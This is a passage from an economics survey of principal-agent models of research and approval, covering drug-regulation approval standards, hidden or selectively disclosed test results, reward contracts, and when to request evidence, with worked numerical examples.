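| | Guo | Escobar and Zhang | Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the results | Both, but only the agent knows his starting belief | Only the agent | Both |
| Who can stop | The agent, until the principal's deadline | The principal, on dates fixed in advance | The agent, and the principal if she keeps the right |
| Agent's bias | Towards continuing | Towards investing sooner | Towards approval, so he rejects too late and approves too early |
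| Commitment | Not needed | Needed to delay good investments | Needed only to give up the right to interrupt |

Simple limits work best for the principal in Guo's model, where she can see successes and the agent is biased towards delay. There, she never has to postpone a project that both sides know to be good. If she depends on the agent's reports, she has to postpone such projects, or he will stop looking.

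In the main models, sampling costs these agents nothing. In a brief extension, Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova add a cost for each unit of time the agent spends sampling. He then gives up sooner, so the principal has less reason to interrupt him. In their example, once the cost reaches 0.16 per unit of time, he rejects no later than she would, and her right to interrupt makes no difference. An agent who bears a sampling cost may also quit before the principal wants him to, and McClellan shows that a public approval rule must then depend on the history of the evidence.

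## Who controls research and who sets the approval standard, 2014 to 2019

A more demanding approval standard makes an agent who pays for his own samples give up sooner, which limits how much evidence the principal can usefully ask for. Henry and Ottaviani study this problem in *Research and the Approval Process*, which they circulated as a working paper in 2014 and published in a much changed version in 2019. In both versions, the agent and the principal start with the same belief, results are public, and neither side pays the other. The agent always decides when to quit, and the regimes they compare differ in how much power the principal has over the approval standard.

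To fit the published model, the earlier project with mixed results must also include a delay for each sample, which reduces the present value of all later payoffs and costs by 2 per cent. The principal bears none of the research cost, so this delay is her only reason to stop asking for evidence. As before, the odds start at 1:1, each sample doubles or halves them and costs the agent 0.05, and approval is worth 1 to him and either 1 or −3 to her.

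### How each side responds to the other

The agent takes the standard as given and decides how much bad news to accept before quitting. If the principal approves at 4:1 or 8:1, he does best by quitting at 1:4. If she approves at 16:1 or 32:1, he does best by quitting at 1:2, and if she requires 64:1, he never starts. Henry and Ottaviani prove that a higher standard always makes him quit at a more favourable belief.

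The principal takes his quitting point as given and decides whether to approve or wait. Suppose he quits at 1:2. At 16:1, approving is worth 0.765 to her and waiting for 32:1 is worth 0.798, so she waits. At 32:1, approving is worth 0.879 and waiting for 64:1 is worth 0.870, so she approves. If delay cost her nothing, she would ask for another sample at any odds. She becomes less demanding when the agent quits earlier, because further testing is then more likely to end with him dropping a project that she would like to keep testing. (The odds in this example move in steps too large for that effect to show.)

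If neither side can commit, each responds optimally to the other, so the principal approves at odds of 32:1 and the agent quits at 1:2. If the agent controls the timing, he applies only once, and she must then approve or reject for good. She approves at any odds above 3:1, where she breaks even, so he applies at 4:1, the lowest such odds that the evidence can reach. If she can instead commit to a standard at the outset, her best choice is 8:1.

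| | Approval at | Agent quits at | Good projects rejected | Bad projects approved | Mean samples | Agent's value | Principal's value | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controls timing | 4:1 | 1:4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3.60 | 0.293 | 0.093 | 0.386 |
| No commitment | 32:1 | 1:2 | 0.492 | 0.016 | 4.43 | 0.014 | 0.191 | 0.204 |
| Principal commits | 8:1 | 1:4 | 0.226 | 0.097 | 5.08 | 0.149 | 0.215 | 0.364 |

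The joint values are summed before rounding. In the published model, evidence arrives continuously, so an agent who controls the timing applies exactly at her break-even belief, and the research is worth nothing to her. She gets 0.093 here only because the odds jump from 2:1 to 4:1.

Henry and Ottaviani match the three regimes to stages in US drug regulation. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research, so companies controlled the timing. A 1938 law let the FDA ask for more evidence, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards in advance. The working paper instead treated the 1962 amendments mainly as a power to demand research, because the legal standard, "substantial evidence", was weak.

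### Why a lenient promise helps both sides

Without commitment, the agent would not believe a promise to approve at odds of 8:1, because once the odds reached that level, approving would be worth 0.556 to the principal and waiting for 32:1 would be worth 0.696. The agent foresees this and quits at 1:2.

Keeping her promise to lower the standard from 32:1 to 8:1 would reduce her value from 0.191 to 0.152 if the agent still quit at 1:2. But he now continues to 1:4, which raises her value to 0.215. Henry and Ottaviani prove that some leniency benefits her whenever the initial belief is in the range where research is worthwhile but she would not yet approve. Because the original standard was already her best response, lowering it slightly barely reduces her value, while the agent's extra persistence clearly increases it. He also prefers the lower standard, so both sides do better than without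 commitment.

Commitment can determine whether any research takes place. If each sample costs 0.06, the agent will not start when he expects an approval standard of 32:1. If the principal commits to 16:1, he tests until the odds either reach that standard or fall to 1:2, which is worth 0.183 to her and 0.034 to him.

The approver's best standard rises with the initial belief. If each sample again costs 0.05, her best standard is 8:1 when the odds start at 1:2 or 1:1, and 32:1 when they start at 2:1. Lowering the standard harms her more when a project starts out promising, because the project is more likely to reach the lower standard. It also helps her less, because the agent is less likely to come near the point where he would quit. If the odds start at 32:1 or above, she approves immediately. If they start at 1:4 or below, the agent won't begin under any standard she would accept.

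She may therefore regret her promise soon after making it. If she commits to a standard of 8:1 when the odds are even, and the first result is favourable, the odds become 2:1. Keeping her promise is then worth 0.345 to her, but a standard of 32:1 would be worth 0.389.

### Which errors matter more

If research were free and immediate, an agent who controlled its timing would test until the belief reached 3/4 or fell to zero, and would win approval with probability (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. All good projects and a third of bad ones would pass, and the principal would gain nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow found the same outcome in 2011 for a persuader who commits in advance to an experiment of his choice. Henry and Ottaviani show that the agent does not need that commitment. A principal who set the standard herself would wait until she knew the truth and would make no errors.

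Henry and Ottaviani prove that costly research can reverse the ranking. Above some cost, the agent's control of timing gives a higher joint value than the principal's commitment. The agent ignores the principal's gain from further testing, so he tends to abandon too many good projects under every regime, most of all when the standard is high. The principal ignores the agent's costs and his gain from approval, so she may demand more evidence than is best for the two of them together. In the example, when a sample costs 0.05, the agent's control gives the highest joint value that any pair of thresholds could achieve. When a sample costs 0.01, the principal's commitment is slightly better, at 0.597 against 0.592, and the best possible value is 0.638.

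In this argument for giving companies more control, a company's profit counts as much as a patient's benefit. A regulator concerned only with patients would still prefer to commit, since in the main example the principal gets 0.215 by committing and 0.093 when the agent controls the timing.

### When the principal cannot make the agent stop

In the 2014 version, the principal also bears the cost of research, for instance because she cares about the burden on patients in trials. The agent may then test for too long.

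Suppose again that delay is harmless, that each side loses 0.05 per sample, and that approval is worth 2.5 to the agent if the project is good and −0.5 if it is bad. If the principal controlled everything, she would keep testing while the odds that the project is good were between 1:2 and 16:1, and her expected payoff would be 0.028. But this agent is so eager for approval that he continues until the odds fall to 1:8. She responds by lowering her approval standard to 8:1, because another sample could now lead to a long run of bad results, with a loss to her on each sample. Starting from even odds, her expected payoff is −0.072 and his is 0.733.

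The approver can end the research by approving the project but not by rejecting it, because the researcher can keep testing after she refuses. He knows that approval will be worth 0.556 to her if the odds reach 8:1. She would get 0 if she could end the research at the start. Henry and Ottaviani also show that research continues over a wider range of evidence than either side would choose alone.

Commitment helps her here by discouraging research. From even odds, her best choice is a standard so high that the agent never starts. In this example it would have to be 65,536:1, so she might as well refuse outright. If the initial belief is somewhat better, she allows research but sets a higher standard than she would without commitment, so that he quits sooner. If it is better still, she approves at once. According to the working paper, the standard in the middle case falls as the initial belief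 rises, but the proof relies on a key inequality that is stated without derivation. If approval could depend on the whole history of the evidence, she could refuse any project whose odds had ever fallen to 1:2, and get her 0.028.

In the working paper's version of agent control, the agent decides when to hand the research over to the principal. She then continues testing until she is ready to decide, and both still bear the cost. He never hands over before the odds reach 16:1, because she would abandon the project if they fell to 1:2. The principal can be worse off with this procedure than without it. If the odds start at 4:1, her expected payoff is 0.316 with it and 0.322 without it, because he keeps testing after the odds reach 8:1, when she would rather approve.

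In an extension of the published model, the regulator counts the gains and costs of both patients and the company. If the drug's price is high, the company again has too much reason to test, and the regulator should set a strict standard or block research altogether. Henry and Ottaviani point out that the FDA can stop human trials before they start. Of the 1,410 applications to begin such trials in 2013, it put 8.9 per cent on hold and eventually authorised half of the applications it had held.

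A regulator who counts everyone's gains may do worse than patients deciding for themselves if the company controls the timing. In the example with delay, suppose the drug is worth 2 to patients if it is good and −2 if it is bad, and its price is 1, which gives both sides the same payoffs as before. The regulator ignores the price, because it only moves money from patients to the company, and so would approve at odds of 1:1. If the odds start at 1:2, the company tests until they reach 1:1 or fall to 1:8. Approval at 1:1 has no net benefit, so the research is wasted and the expected joint loss is 0.098. Patients who pay the price wait until the odds reach 4:1, and the joint value is then 0.118.

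### A fine for exaggerating

The working paper also lets the agent misreport his evidence. Suppose he stops at belief p but reports stronger evidence. If the project wins approval and proves to be bad, he expects a fine C, which grows with the size of the exaggeration. Approval is then worth

p × v_G + (1 − p) × (v_B − C)

to him, where v_G and v_B are his gains from a good and a bad project. A very small exaggeration costs him almost nothing, while more research costs money, so he stops a little short of the announced standard and exaggerates the rest. The principal is not deceived, because she can work out where he stops. She can raise the announced standard until he stops at the true level of evidence that she wants.

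The fine also helps her by making approval less valuable to the agent, so he quits sooner after bad results, which is what she wants when he tests for too long. An infinite fine would not do this, since he would then report truthfully and never pay it. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that whenever her best standard would allow some research, a finite fine leaves her strictly better off than truthful reports could. Their proof is only a sketch that relies on a diagram.

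The result does not appear in the published version, which assumes truthful reporting and mentions costly misreporting only as a possible extension. The argument for it would fail in the main published model, where the agent already quits earlier than the principal wants and a possible fine would make him quit even earlier. The argument might still apply to a regulator who faces a high price and too much testing.

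### What the principal cannot do without payments

Apart from the fine, the principal's only instrument is the standard, but she would like to influence two thresholds. Payments could let her move them separately. Suppose again that a sample costs 0.06 and she cannot commit, so the agent does not start sampling. A subsidy of 0.01 per sample would lead him to start. It would cost her about 0.04 on average, and the research would be worth 0.19 to her. The working paper excludes such payments because approval bodies generally do not use them.

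The published version includes a price that patients pay the company, but fixes it before research begins because the agencies that approve drugs typically do not set their prices. The timing of the price matters. In the last drug example, if the company could set the price when it applied for approval, it could charge 1.2 at odds of 4:1, which is all that patients expect to gain from the drug at those odds. Its gains would then equal the joint gains, so it would choose the jointly best thresholds under any of the three regimes. If patients could set the price then, they would offer nothing, and the company would never begin testing.

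## Approval standards that change as evidence comes in, 2022

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a principal who can commit chooses one standard and keeps it. McClellan lets the principal commit to any rule, including one whose standard depends on the whole history of results. The principal's best rule starts with a strict standard and relaxes it if the results are bad. She relaxes it because the agent would otherwise soon abandon the project, and a principal who pays little or nothing for the research would often rather he continued.

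### An agent who can leave at any time

Both sides start with the same belief and watch the same evidence, X. It drifts upward at rate μ if the project is good and downward at the same rate if it is bad, with random noise of variance σ² per unit of time. The logarithm of the odds at time t is

log(odds at t) = log(starting odds) + (2μ/σ²)X_t,

so X_t contains everything that the results reveal about the project. Approving a good project is worth 1 to each side. Approving a bad one is worth f to the principal, which is negative, and a to the agent, which lies between f and 1. Rejection is worth 0 to both. The agent pays more for sampling than she does, and no money passes between them. The running example fits this model with f = −3, a = 1 and no sampling cost for the principal.

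The agent can quit whenever he likes, so the participation constraint has to hold after every history. McClellan calls this the dynamic participation constraint.

McClellan proves in *Supplement to “Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms”* (2022) that a fixed standard with a fixed rejection point would be best if the agent could refuse only at the start. With only one constraint, the principal's problem amounts to maximising a weighted sum of her payoff and the agent's. One person with those combined preferences would face a problem like Wald's and solve it with two fixed thresholds.

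Suppose a sample costs the agent 0.08, delay is harmless and the odds start at 1:1. If he could commit in advance, the principal could approve at 8:1 and require him to keep sampling until the odds fell to 1:4. The agreement is worth 0.029 to him at the start, so he would accept it, and she would get 0.242. But if the odds fall to 1:2, he expects to lose 0.067 by continuing, so he stops there if he is free to leave. That reduces her value to 0.167.

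### Lowering the standard to keep him

When the agent is about to quit at odds of 1:2, the principal can lower the approval standard from 8:1 to 4:1. He then has a 0.222 chance of approval and takes 2.6 more samples on average, at a cost of 0.208. His expected gain is 0.014, so he continues until the odds reach 4:1 or fall to 1:4. An approval at 4:1 is worth 0.2 to the principal, so the extra sampling has an expected value of 0.044 to her. The odds fall to 1:2 before reaching 8:1 with probability 0.7, so lowering the standard adds 0.031 to her expected value at the start.

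| Approval standard | Approval if good | Approval if bad | Mean samples | Agent's value | Principal's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:1 throughout | 0.533 | 0.067 | 2.80 | 0.076 | 0.167 |
| 8:1, then 4:1 once the odds have fallen to 1:2 | 0.782 | 0.129 | 4.62 | 0.086 | 0.198 |
| 4:1 throughout | 0.800 | 0.200 | 3.60 | 0.212 | 0.100 |

A standard of 4:1 from the start keeps the agent working until the odds fall to 1:4, but it is unnecessarily lenient on projects whose odds never fall to 1:2, which he would have taken to 8:1 anyway. The falling standard drops only when he would otherwise leave. The principal is in effect using leniency as a substitute for money, which she can't pay him. A 2026 scheme would instead refund trial costs.

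At odds of 1:4, the principal lets the agent quit. Even an approval standard of 2:1 would not persuade him to stay, and she would lose 1/3 if she approved at 2:1.

She also has to keep the lower standard if the results improve. The odds must pass through 1:1 to climb from 1:2 to 4:1. If the agent expected her to restore the standard of 8:1 when the odds reached 1:1, the concession would be worthless to him and he would quit at 1:2 as before.

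### The best rule

McClellan's first theorem describes the best rule when the agent has no private information. Let M_t be the lowest level that the evidence has reached by time t. Let S(m) be the highest fixed standard at which the agent would keep sampling until the evidence fell to m. There is then an initial standard B₁ and a rejection point b such that the principal should

approve as soon as X_t ≥ min{B₁, S(M_t)}, and reject as soon as X_t ≤ b.

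The standard therefore stays at B₁ until the evidence is so poor that the agent would otherwise quit. After that, each new low in the evidence lowers it just enough to keep him from quitting. Otherwise it stays the same, even when the evidence improves. At every new low he is indifferent between quitting and continuing. He knows that further bad results will lower the standard but also make him more pessimistic, and the two effects cancel.

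In the running example, the odds move in large steps, so the principal has to concede slightly more than necessary. Suppose instead that evidence arrives in very small steps and that a given amount of information costs the agent the same. The standard then falls as follows.

| Lowest odds so far | Approval standard |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 23:1 |
| 2:3 | 12:1 |
| 1:2 | 7.5:1 |
| 2:5 | 5.2:1 |
| 1:3 | 3.9:1 |
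| 2:7 | 3:1, and she rejects |

This rule is worth about 0.24 to the principal, compared with only 0.16 for the best fixed standard, which is between 7:1 and 8:1. The agent only breaks even under the falling standard, whereas the fixed standard would leave him with about 0.09.

The standard in the table starts to fall immediately because the principal loses nothing from delay or sampling, so at every point she asks for as much evidence as the agent is willing to gather. If delay hurt her, she might start with a lower standard and hold it constant for a time.

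The table ends where it does because the principal breaks even at odds of 3:1. McClellan explains in a 2017 version that a principal with no sampling cost never rejects a project while the standard is above those odds, because she could always gain by lowering it a little further. Below those odds, she would approve projects at a loss. A principal who bears some of the sampling cost may give up earlier.

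### How the proof works

The theorem is difficult to prove because the agent can plan to quit in infinitely many ways. He might leave on a certain date, for example, or after a certain pattern of results. Economists often handle such problems by tracking the payoff the principal has promised the agent. Here they would also have to track the belief, which leads to a partial differential equation that is hard to analyse.

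McClellan begins with an easier problem, in which the agent can only choose from a finite list of plans to quit when the evidence falls to a certain level. The principal has fewer deviations to deter, so she can do at least as well as in the original problem.

The next step is to assign a Lagrange multiplier to each temptation to quit, which turns the constrained problem into one that a single decision-maker could solve. Only the current evidence changes between two levels on the list, so the best standard is constant there. When the evidence first falls to a level at which the constraint binds, the agent is indifferent between quitting and continuing, whatever path the evidence took. The same argument applies to the next level down, and the agent's indifference at each level determines the standard.

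As the list becomes finer, these steps merge into the rule in the theorem. McClellan then checks that under this rule the agent cannot gain from any plan to quit early, including plans not on the list. The rule therefore achieves the upper bound from the easier problem while satisfying all the constraints of the original problem.

The same form of rule remains best even if the gain from approval is not a simple average of what good and bad projects are worth. For example, doctors may prescribe a drug more widely when the evidence for it is stronger.

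### Long trials and the starting belief

Under a fixed standard of 8:1, one in nine approved projects is bad, however long testing took. Under the falling standard, a project approved after a long trial probably had a run of poor results and met a lower standard. In the two-step example, approvals at 8:1 take 4.6 samples on average and one in nine is a mistake, compared with 6.6 samples and one in five for approvals at 4:1.

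McClellan reported in 2017 that longer clinical trials in FDA data were associated with more errors, though the published article omits this analysis. This pattern alone would not show that approval standards fall. As the published article notes, Fudenberg and colleagues found a similar relationship for a single decision-maker who does not know how much her options differ.

The starting belief matters less than with fixed standards. Henry and Ottaviani's principal set a standard of 8:1 for a project that started at even odds and 32:1 for one that started at 2:1. McClellan proves that under the best flexible rule, the standard depends on the lowest odds reached, and the rejection point is always the same. In the table above, projects that started at 4:1 and 1:1 both face a standard of 7.5:1 once their odds have fallen to 1:2.

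The proof compares what the principal would do from odds of 1:2 onward for two projects, one that starts at those odds and one that falls to them. If she had a better plan for the first project, she could switch to it when the second project's odds fell to 1:2. The agent would have no new reason to quit before then, so her original plan for the second project could not have been the best.

### Keeping the promise without commitment

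The falling standard seems to depend heavily on commitment. In the two-step example, suppose the odds have fallen to 1:2 and then recovered to 4:1. The principal has promised to approve, but she would prefer more evidence if the agent would keep collecting it.

McClellan shows that the agent's response can hold the principal to her promise. Suppose he can pause testing at no cost, and she can approve the project during a pause. He pauses as soon as the odds reach the promised standard, and he doesn't resume, because he expects approval at any moment and more samples would cost him money. She then learns nothing new by waiting, so she approves. If he pauses before the odds reach the standard, she expects him to resume at once, so she doesn't approve.

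Neither side gains by departing from this behaviour, and the outcome is the same as under commitment. But this behaviour is only one possible equilibrium, and it requires both sides to remember the lowest odds and agree on which standard they imply.

The result also depends on what happens when the agent stops. In the 2017 version, McClellan considers an agent who can only quit for good, and assumes that both sides respond only to the current odds. The standard is then fixed, as in Henry and Ottaviani's case without commitment, and the principal does worse. If she can still approve after he quits, he stops as soon as the odds reach her break-even point, and she gains nothing from his research.

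### A fast track for the optimist

McClellan also considers an agent who has private information before trials begin, for instance from animal studies. This signal makes him either an optimist or a pessimist about the project. The principal offers two approval rules, and the agent chooses one by reporting his type.

The principal would often like to ask an optimistic agent for less new evidence, which gives a pessimistic agent a reason to pretend to be optimistic. The pessimistic agent could also lie and plan to quit early, so the rules have to deter lying and early quitting together.

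McClellan's second theorem covers the case in which the optimist is sufficiently confident and the principal bears no sampling cost. The pessimist's rule has the same form as before, with a standard that starts flat and then falls. The optimist's rule can take the form of a fast track:

1. The standard starts low and stays there as long as the evidence remains above a certain failure point.
2. If the evidence falls to that point, the fast track ends and the standard jumps up. The new standard is just high enough that a pessimist who had lied would be willing to quit.
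3. Further lows bring the standard down gradually, leaving such a pessimist no better off than if he quit.
4. The standard then levels off, and from there the principal treats the agent as she would have if she had known from the start that he was an optimist.

The higher standard hurts an honest optimist and is stricter than the principal would like. She imposes it after bad results because a pessimist thinks bad results are more likely, so the threat matters more to a pessimist who has claimed to be an optimist. This lets her set a lower standard at the start.

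Suppose that a sample costs 0.02 and that the agent's private odds are 2:1 if he is an optimist and 1:2 if he is a pessimist. The fast track approves the project when favourable results lead unfavourable ones by two, and it ends if they fall two behind. The optimist puts the probability of falling two behind at 0.4, and the pessimist puts it at 0.6.

When it ends, the optimist's odds are 1:2 and the pessimist's are 1:8. If the principal still required a lead of two, a pessimist who had lied would continue, with an expected gain of 0.031. If she raises the requirement to a lead of four, he quits, but the optimist still finds it worthwhile to continue. Rejecting the project outright would punish the liar no more than this and would end the honest agent's research. If favourable results later fall three behind, she can lower the requirement to two again, because by then the pessimist would quit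 even at that standard.

The optimist can face a higher standard than the pessimist throughout if the principal has to offer the pessimist very easy terms to persuade him to test at all. McClellan shows that this can't happen if even the pessimist's starting odds are above the principal's break-even point.

Private information also makes commitment essential. To stop the pessimist from lying, the principal may have to offer him a rule so generous that she approves some projects below her break-even odds. She would reject those projects if she could reconsider.

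### When higher testing costs help the principal

If both sides have the same information, an increase in the agent's sampling cost always hurts the principal, because the agent becomes more inclined to quit. If the agent has private information, a higher cost can help her. Suppose testing is free to the agent and he values approval equally whether the project is good or bad. Then the principal can't separate agents with good projects from those with bad ones, so she can do no better than offer both the same rule. If testing is very expensive, an agent who is sure that his project is bad won't begin, so a short test is enough to identify the good projects.

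McClellan takes this as a reason for making companies pay for their own trials. The proof uses an extreme case, in which the agent knows the truth and evidence accumulates very slowly, so it shows only that higher costs can help, not that they do at the costs drug companies face.

The principal also does better when the agent knows for certain whether the project is good than when he knows no more than she does. She could offer him the same rule she would offer an uninformed agent. If the project is good, he is more confident and still never quits early, so she loses nothing. If it is bad, he quits sooner, so she approves fewer bad projects.

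### Second trials and expedited approval

A regulator can lower the approval standard, without announcing a new one, by allowing a second trial on the same terms as the first. In the two-step example, suppose a trial succeeds when favourable results lead by three and fails when they fall one behind. Starting from even odds, success brings the odds to 8:1 and failure brings them to 1:2. If the company may run a second trial with the same criteria after a failure, success raises the odds from 1:2 to only 4:1, so less total evidence is needed for approval. If the second trial also failed, success in a third would lead to approval at only 2:1, below the principal's break-even point.

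McClellan points out that drug companies often run further trials after a failure and win approval if those succeed. A single decision-maker with Wald's fixed thresholds would have no reason to allow this. McClellan also cites the FDA's 2018 proposal to drop one of the success criteria in trials of Alzheimer's drugs, after repeated failures had discouraged companies from investing. That case involves many drugs rather than one, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. In an earlier extension, McClellan considered two agents with related projects who come to the regulator one after the other. If the chance of a good project is low enough, the regulator should set a lower standard for the second agent after rejecting the first.

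The FDA's Fast Track and Accelerated Approval programmes resemble the optimist's rule because they offer quicker approval or approval on weaker evidence, and the agency can remove a drug if later results are poor. But these programmes are for serious conditions with unmet medical needs, which the agency can judge for itself, whereas the model's fast track is for companies that are privately confident in their drugs.

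Lopomo, Ridley and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Conditional Drug Approval*, study a company that may sell a drug while it runs a confirmatory trial. In their model, the company has private information about the trial's cost but not about the drug's quality. They too find that the regulator may do best by committing to a lower standard for final approval, because more companies will then pay for the trial. They use separate periods instead of continuous evidence, because late-stage trials usually have fixed endpoints and reveal their results all at once. A standard that falls with every new low would be hard to apply within such a trial, but a regulator could lower it between trials.

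## Agents who can hide or select test results, 2021 to 2026

McClellan's falling standard depends on the principal seeing every result. If the agent tests in private, the results he shows her may be genuine, but she doesn't know how many others he has left out.

*Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) gives an example in which a project has even odds of being good before any testing, and a test is right with probability 0.8. The agent may repeat the test, and he shows the principal one favourable result if he gets one.

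| Tests he may run | Favourable result to show if good | Favourable result to show if bad | Odds after she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4:1 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.360 | 2.7:1 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.590 | 1.7:1 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 1.1:1 |

A principal who breaks even at 3:1 odds should approve after a favourable result from a single test, but not if the agent could have run two and hidden one, because she then learns only that at least one test went well. If she saw the whole record, the agent's reasons for stopping would not affect her belief.

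The cost of testing limits the damage from selective reporting. If approval is worth 1 to the agent whether the project is good or bad, he repeats the test as long as his chance of a favourable result exceeds the cost. That chance is 0.5 at first and 0.32 after one unfavourable result, and it never falls below 0.2. If a test costs 0.4, he runs it once, and a favourable result keeps its full 4:1 weight as evidence that the project is good. If it costs 0.1, he continues until he gets a favourable result, so the principal learns nothing from it. In a laboratory experiment, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026, *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*) confirmed the main qualitative predictions of a model of such selection.

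### When secrecy leads to more testing

Making all tests public can discourage testing. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studies a regulator who must decide whether to keep a company's product on the market. The company can test the product for free until a deadline. It loses from selling a bad product, perhaps through lawsuits, but less than the regulator does. Testing may prove that the product is good or that it is bad. Proof arrives faster for a good product, so finding nothing makes it more likely that the product is bad.

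For example, suppose the odds that the product is good are 6:1 and the deadline is two years away. Each year of testing produces proof with probability 3/4 if the product is good and 1/2 if it is bad. A year without proof halves the odds, so they fall to 3:1 after one such year and 3:2 after two. Keeping a good product gives the principal and the agent a payoff of 1 each, and keeping a bad one gives the principal −3 and the agent −0.5. The principal therefore wants to keep the product at odds of 3:1 or better, and the agent wants to keep it at 1:2 or better.

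If the principal can see the tests, the agent stops after one year without proof. A second year of testing might prove that the product is bad, which he would want to know. But if it proved nothing, the principal would withdraw a product that he still wants to sell. After the first year, stopping is worth 0.625 to him and continuing is worth 0.563.

If the tests are hidden, he uses both years. He reveals proof that the product is bad and otherwise stays silent. A bad product escapes detection for two years with probability 1/4, so his silence raises the odds that the product is good to 24:1, and she keeps it. She would have withdrawn it in some of these cases if she had known he found nothing, but she gains more from the extra bad products he exposes.

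| Agent's loss from a bad product | Tests | Principal's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Visible | 0.643 | 0.821 |
| 0.5 | Hidden | 0.750 | 0.839 |
| 1 | Visible | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 1 | Hidden | 0.750 | 0.821 |

When the agent loses 1 from a bad product, he tests for both years even in public, so secrecy only lets him conceal an inconclusive search. Herresthal proves that hidden testing can make both sides better off exactly when the principal initially favours keeping the product and the conflict between them is large enough. This requires the agent's break-even odds to be no higher than the principal's multiplied by the probability that a good product yields no proof in the time left when he would stop. In this example the limit is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, so secrecy helps the principal if the agent loses 0.75 or less from a bad product.

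The principal can do better by inspecting the findings occasionally than by keeping them completely secret. In Herresthal's 2021 version, she chooses in advance the probability that she will see all the findings at the deadline. When the agent loses 0.5 from a bad product, the best probability is 1/2. He is then just willing to test for the second year, and her value rises to 0.777.

The benefit of secrecy depends on the agent caring whether the product is good. If he only wanted to sell it, he would have no reason to look for faults, and his silence would not reassure the decision maker. Even when he does care, secrecy has no effect in another equilibrium, where she treats silence as bad news. The benefit can also disappear if the agent is in a hurry, because he would show proof of a good product at once, and later silence would mean he had found none. Herresthal shows that the benefit can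 remain even then if evidence accumulates gradually instead of arriving as proof.

Secrecy is also preferable in other models, for different reasons. Herresthal describes a 2009 model by Henry in which a researcher commits to an amount of research and the decision-maker can work out how much he did. The decision-maker treats every missing result as unfavourable, so the researcher gains nothing by hiding results, but he does more research than he would if it were public. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) find that the decision-maker always prefers not to observe the search when the agent can design it flexibly and may pay to have its outcome certified.

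### Rewarding successes when the agent can hide failures

A principal who commits to rewards can make hiding failures unprofitable. *Optimal Contract to Reward Private Experimentation* (Fu, 2017) gives the example of a professor who writes references for a student. The student can take many exams and internships in private and mention only the successes. The professor wants the reference to match the student's true quality, which neither of them knows at first.

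In Fu's numerical example, the agent is good with probability 0.4. A good agent is worth 3 and passes every test, while a bad one is worth 0 and passes each test with probability 0.4. Each test costs 1. The principal pays the agent a reward, which can't be negative, and loses the square of the difference between the reward and the agent's worth.

The agent may stop too early, because testing is expensive and he can settle for a smaller reward. He may also test too much. He learns from a single failure that he is bad, but he can hide it and continue until he has enough passes. Each further pass costs a bad agent 1/0.4 = 2.5 on average, so the reward for one more pass must not exceed 2.5.

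If the agent can prove a failure, the best contract pays 2.86 for two passes and 0.44 for a record that includes a failure. He would not start testing without the smaller payment, because the tests cost him 1.64 on average and he is worth only 1.2 on average. An agent who fails after one pass could raise his payment by 2.42 by replacing the failure with another pass, but it would cost him 2.5. The principal does as well as if she could watch the tests. Her expected loss is 0.89, compared with 2.16 if she paid every agent the average worth of 1.2.

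Three passes would provide more information but would require a bonus of 2.74, enough to tempt a failed agent to keep testing. She would have to reduce the last step to 2.5 and pay more to agents who fail late. Cheaper tests create the same problem. If a test cost 0.8, another pass would cost a bad agent only 2.0, and even the two-pass contract would fail.

If the agent can't prove a failure, he could collect the 0.44 without taking a test. Fu's best contract then pays nothing for no passes, 0.69 for one and 3.11 for two. Rewarding the first pass gives him a reason to begin, but the principal's expected loss rises to 1.00. In general, early increases in the reward keep the agent from stopping too soon, and limits on later increases keep him from continuing after a failure.

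### Asking for more evidence after good news

Without payments, the principal can still choose when to request a test. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, study this choice when the facts may change before she decides. Their main application is the US waiting list for liver transplants, where sicker patients have priority. Transplant centres must update each patient's severity score at intervals of a week to a year, and may also send updates in between. They tend to report increases in priority promptly and delay reporting decreases.

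The model has two periods. At the end of the second, the principal wants to give priority only to a patient who needs it then, but the agent always wants priority. In either period, he can run a test that reveals the current state, and he can hide the result but not falsify it. He may also learn the state without testing.

Suppose the patient qualifies in the first period with probability 0.9, and his status stays the same in the second with probability 0.8. Each test lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.12, even if the principal didn't ask for it. Without a test, the agent learns the patient's current status half the time. A correct decision is worth 1 to the principal, and priority is worth 1 to the agent.

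If the agent reported everything, the principal would request a test in the second period only if she had received no result in the first. Either result in the first period would be reliable enough that another test would not be worth its cost. This policy would give her 0.890.

But the agent can test early and report only a favourable result. She then asks for nothing more, and he gets priority even if the patient's condition has changed. If the result is unfavourable, he hides it and hopes to learn something better for free. This plan is worth 0.790 to him, compared with 0.765 if he waits for her request, and it reduces her value to 0.690.

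Her best response is to request a second test after a favourable report or no report, but not after an unfavourable one. An early favourable result no longer spares him the later test, so he has no reason to pay for an early test. He is also willing to admit an unfavourable result, because he wouldn't pay for another test anyway when the chance that the state has improved is only 0.2. Her value is 0.881, almost what she would get from an honest agent.

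The principal should not always ask for more evidence after good news. If testing is expensive enough for her and the agent would not gain by testing early, she should grant priority after a favourable first report without checking again. If testing is cheap for both, she should request a test in the second period whatever the agent reported in the first. For liver patients, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest shortening the interval before the next update after a result that raises a patient's priority.

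### Which discoveries to reward

In *Brave New Data*, Zou (2026) considers a principal who can pay for proof, such as a company that hires experts to check whether tasks belong in an AI benchmark. The expert starts with a private belief about whether a task is suitable, and the principal considers all beliefs equally likely. The expert then looks for either proof that the task is suitable or proof that it is not. The search takes effort equal to kq²/2 and, if the proof exists, finds it with probability q. The principal loses 1 if she makes the wrong decision, and the expert cares only about his pay and his effort.

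At a given level of effort, the principal would like the agent to look for proof of whichever answer he thinks less likely, because finding it would change her decision. But if the rewards for proving either answer are equal, he looks for proof of the likelier one, which he has a better chance of finding. She can't solve this by basing the rewards on his stated belief, because he would misstate it to get the better reward. Zou proves that she can do no better than to ignore his stated belief when setting the rewards and pay him nothing if he presents no proof.

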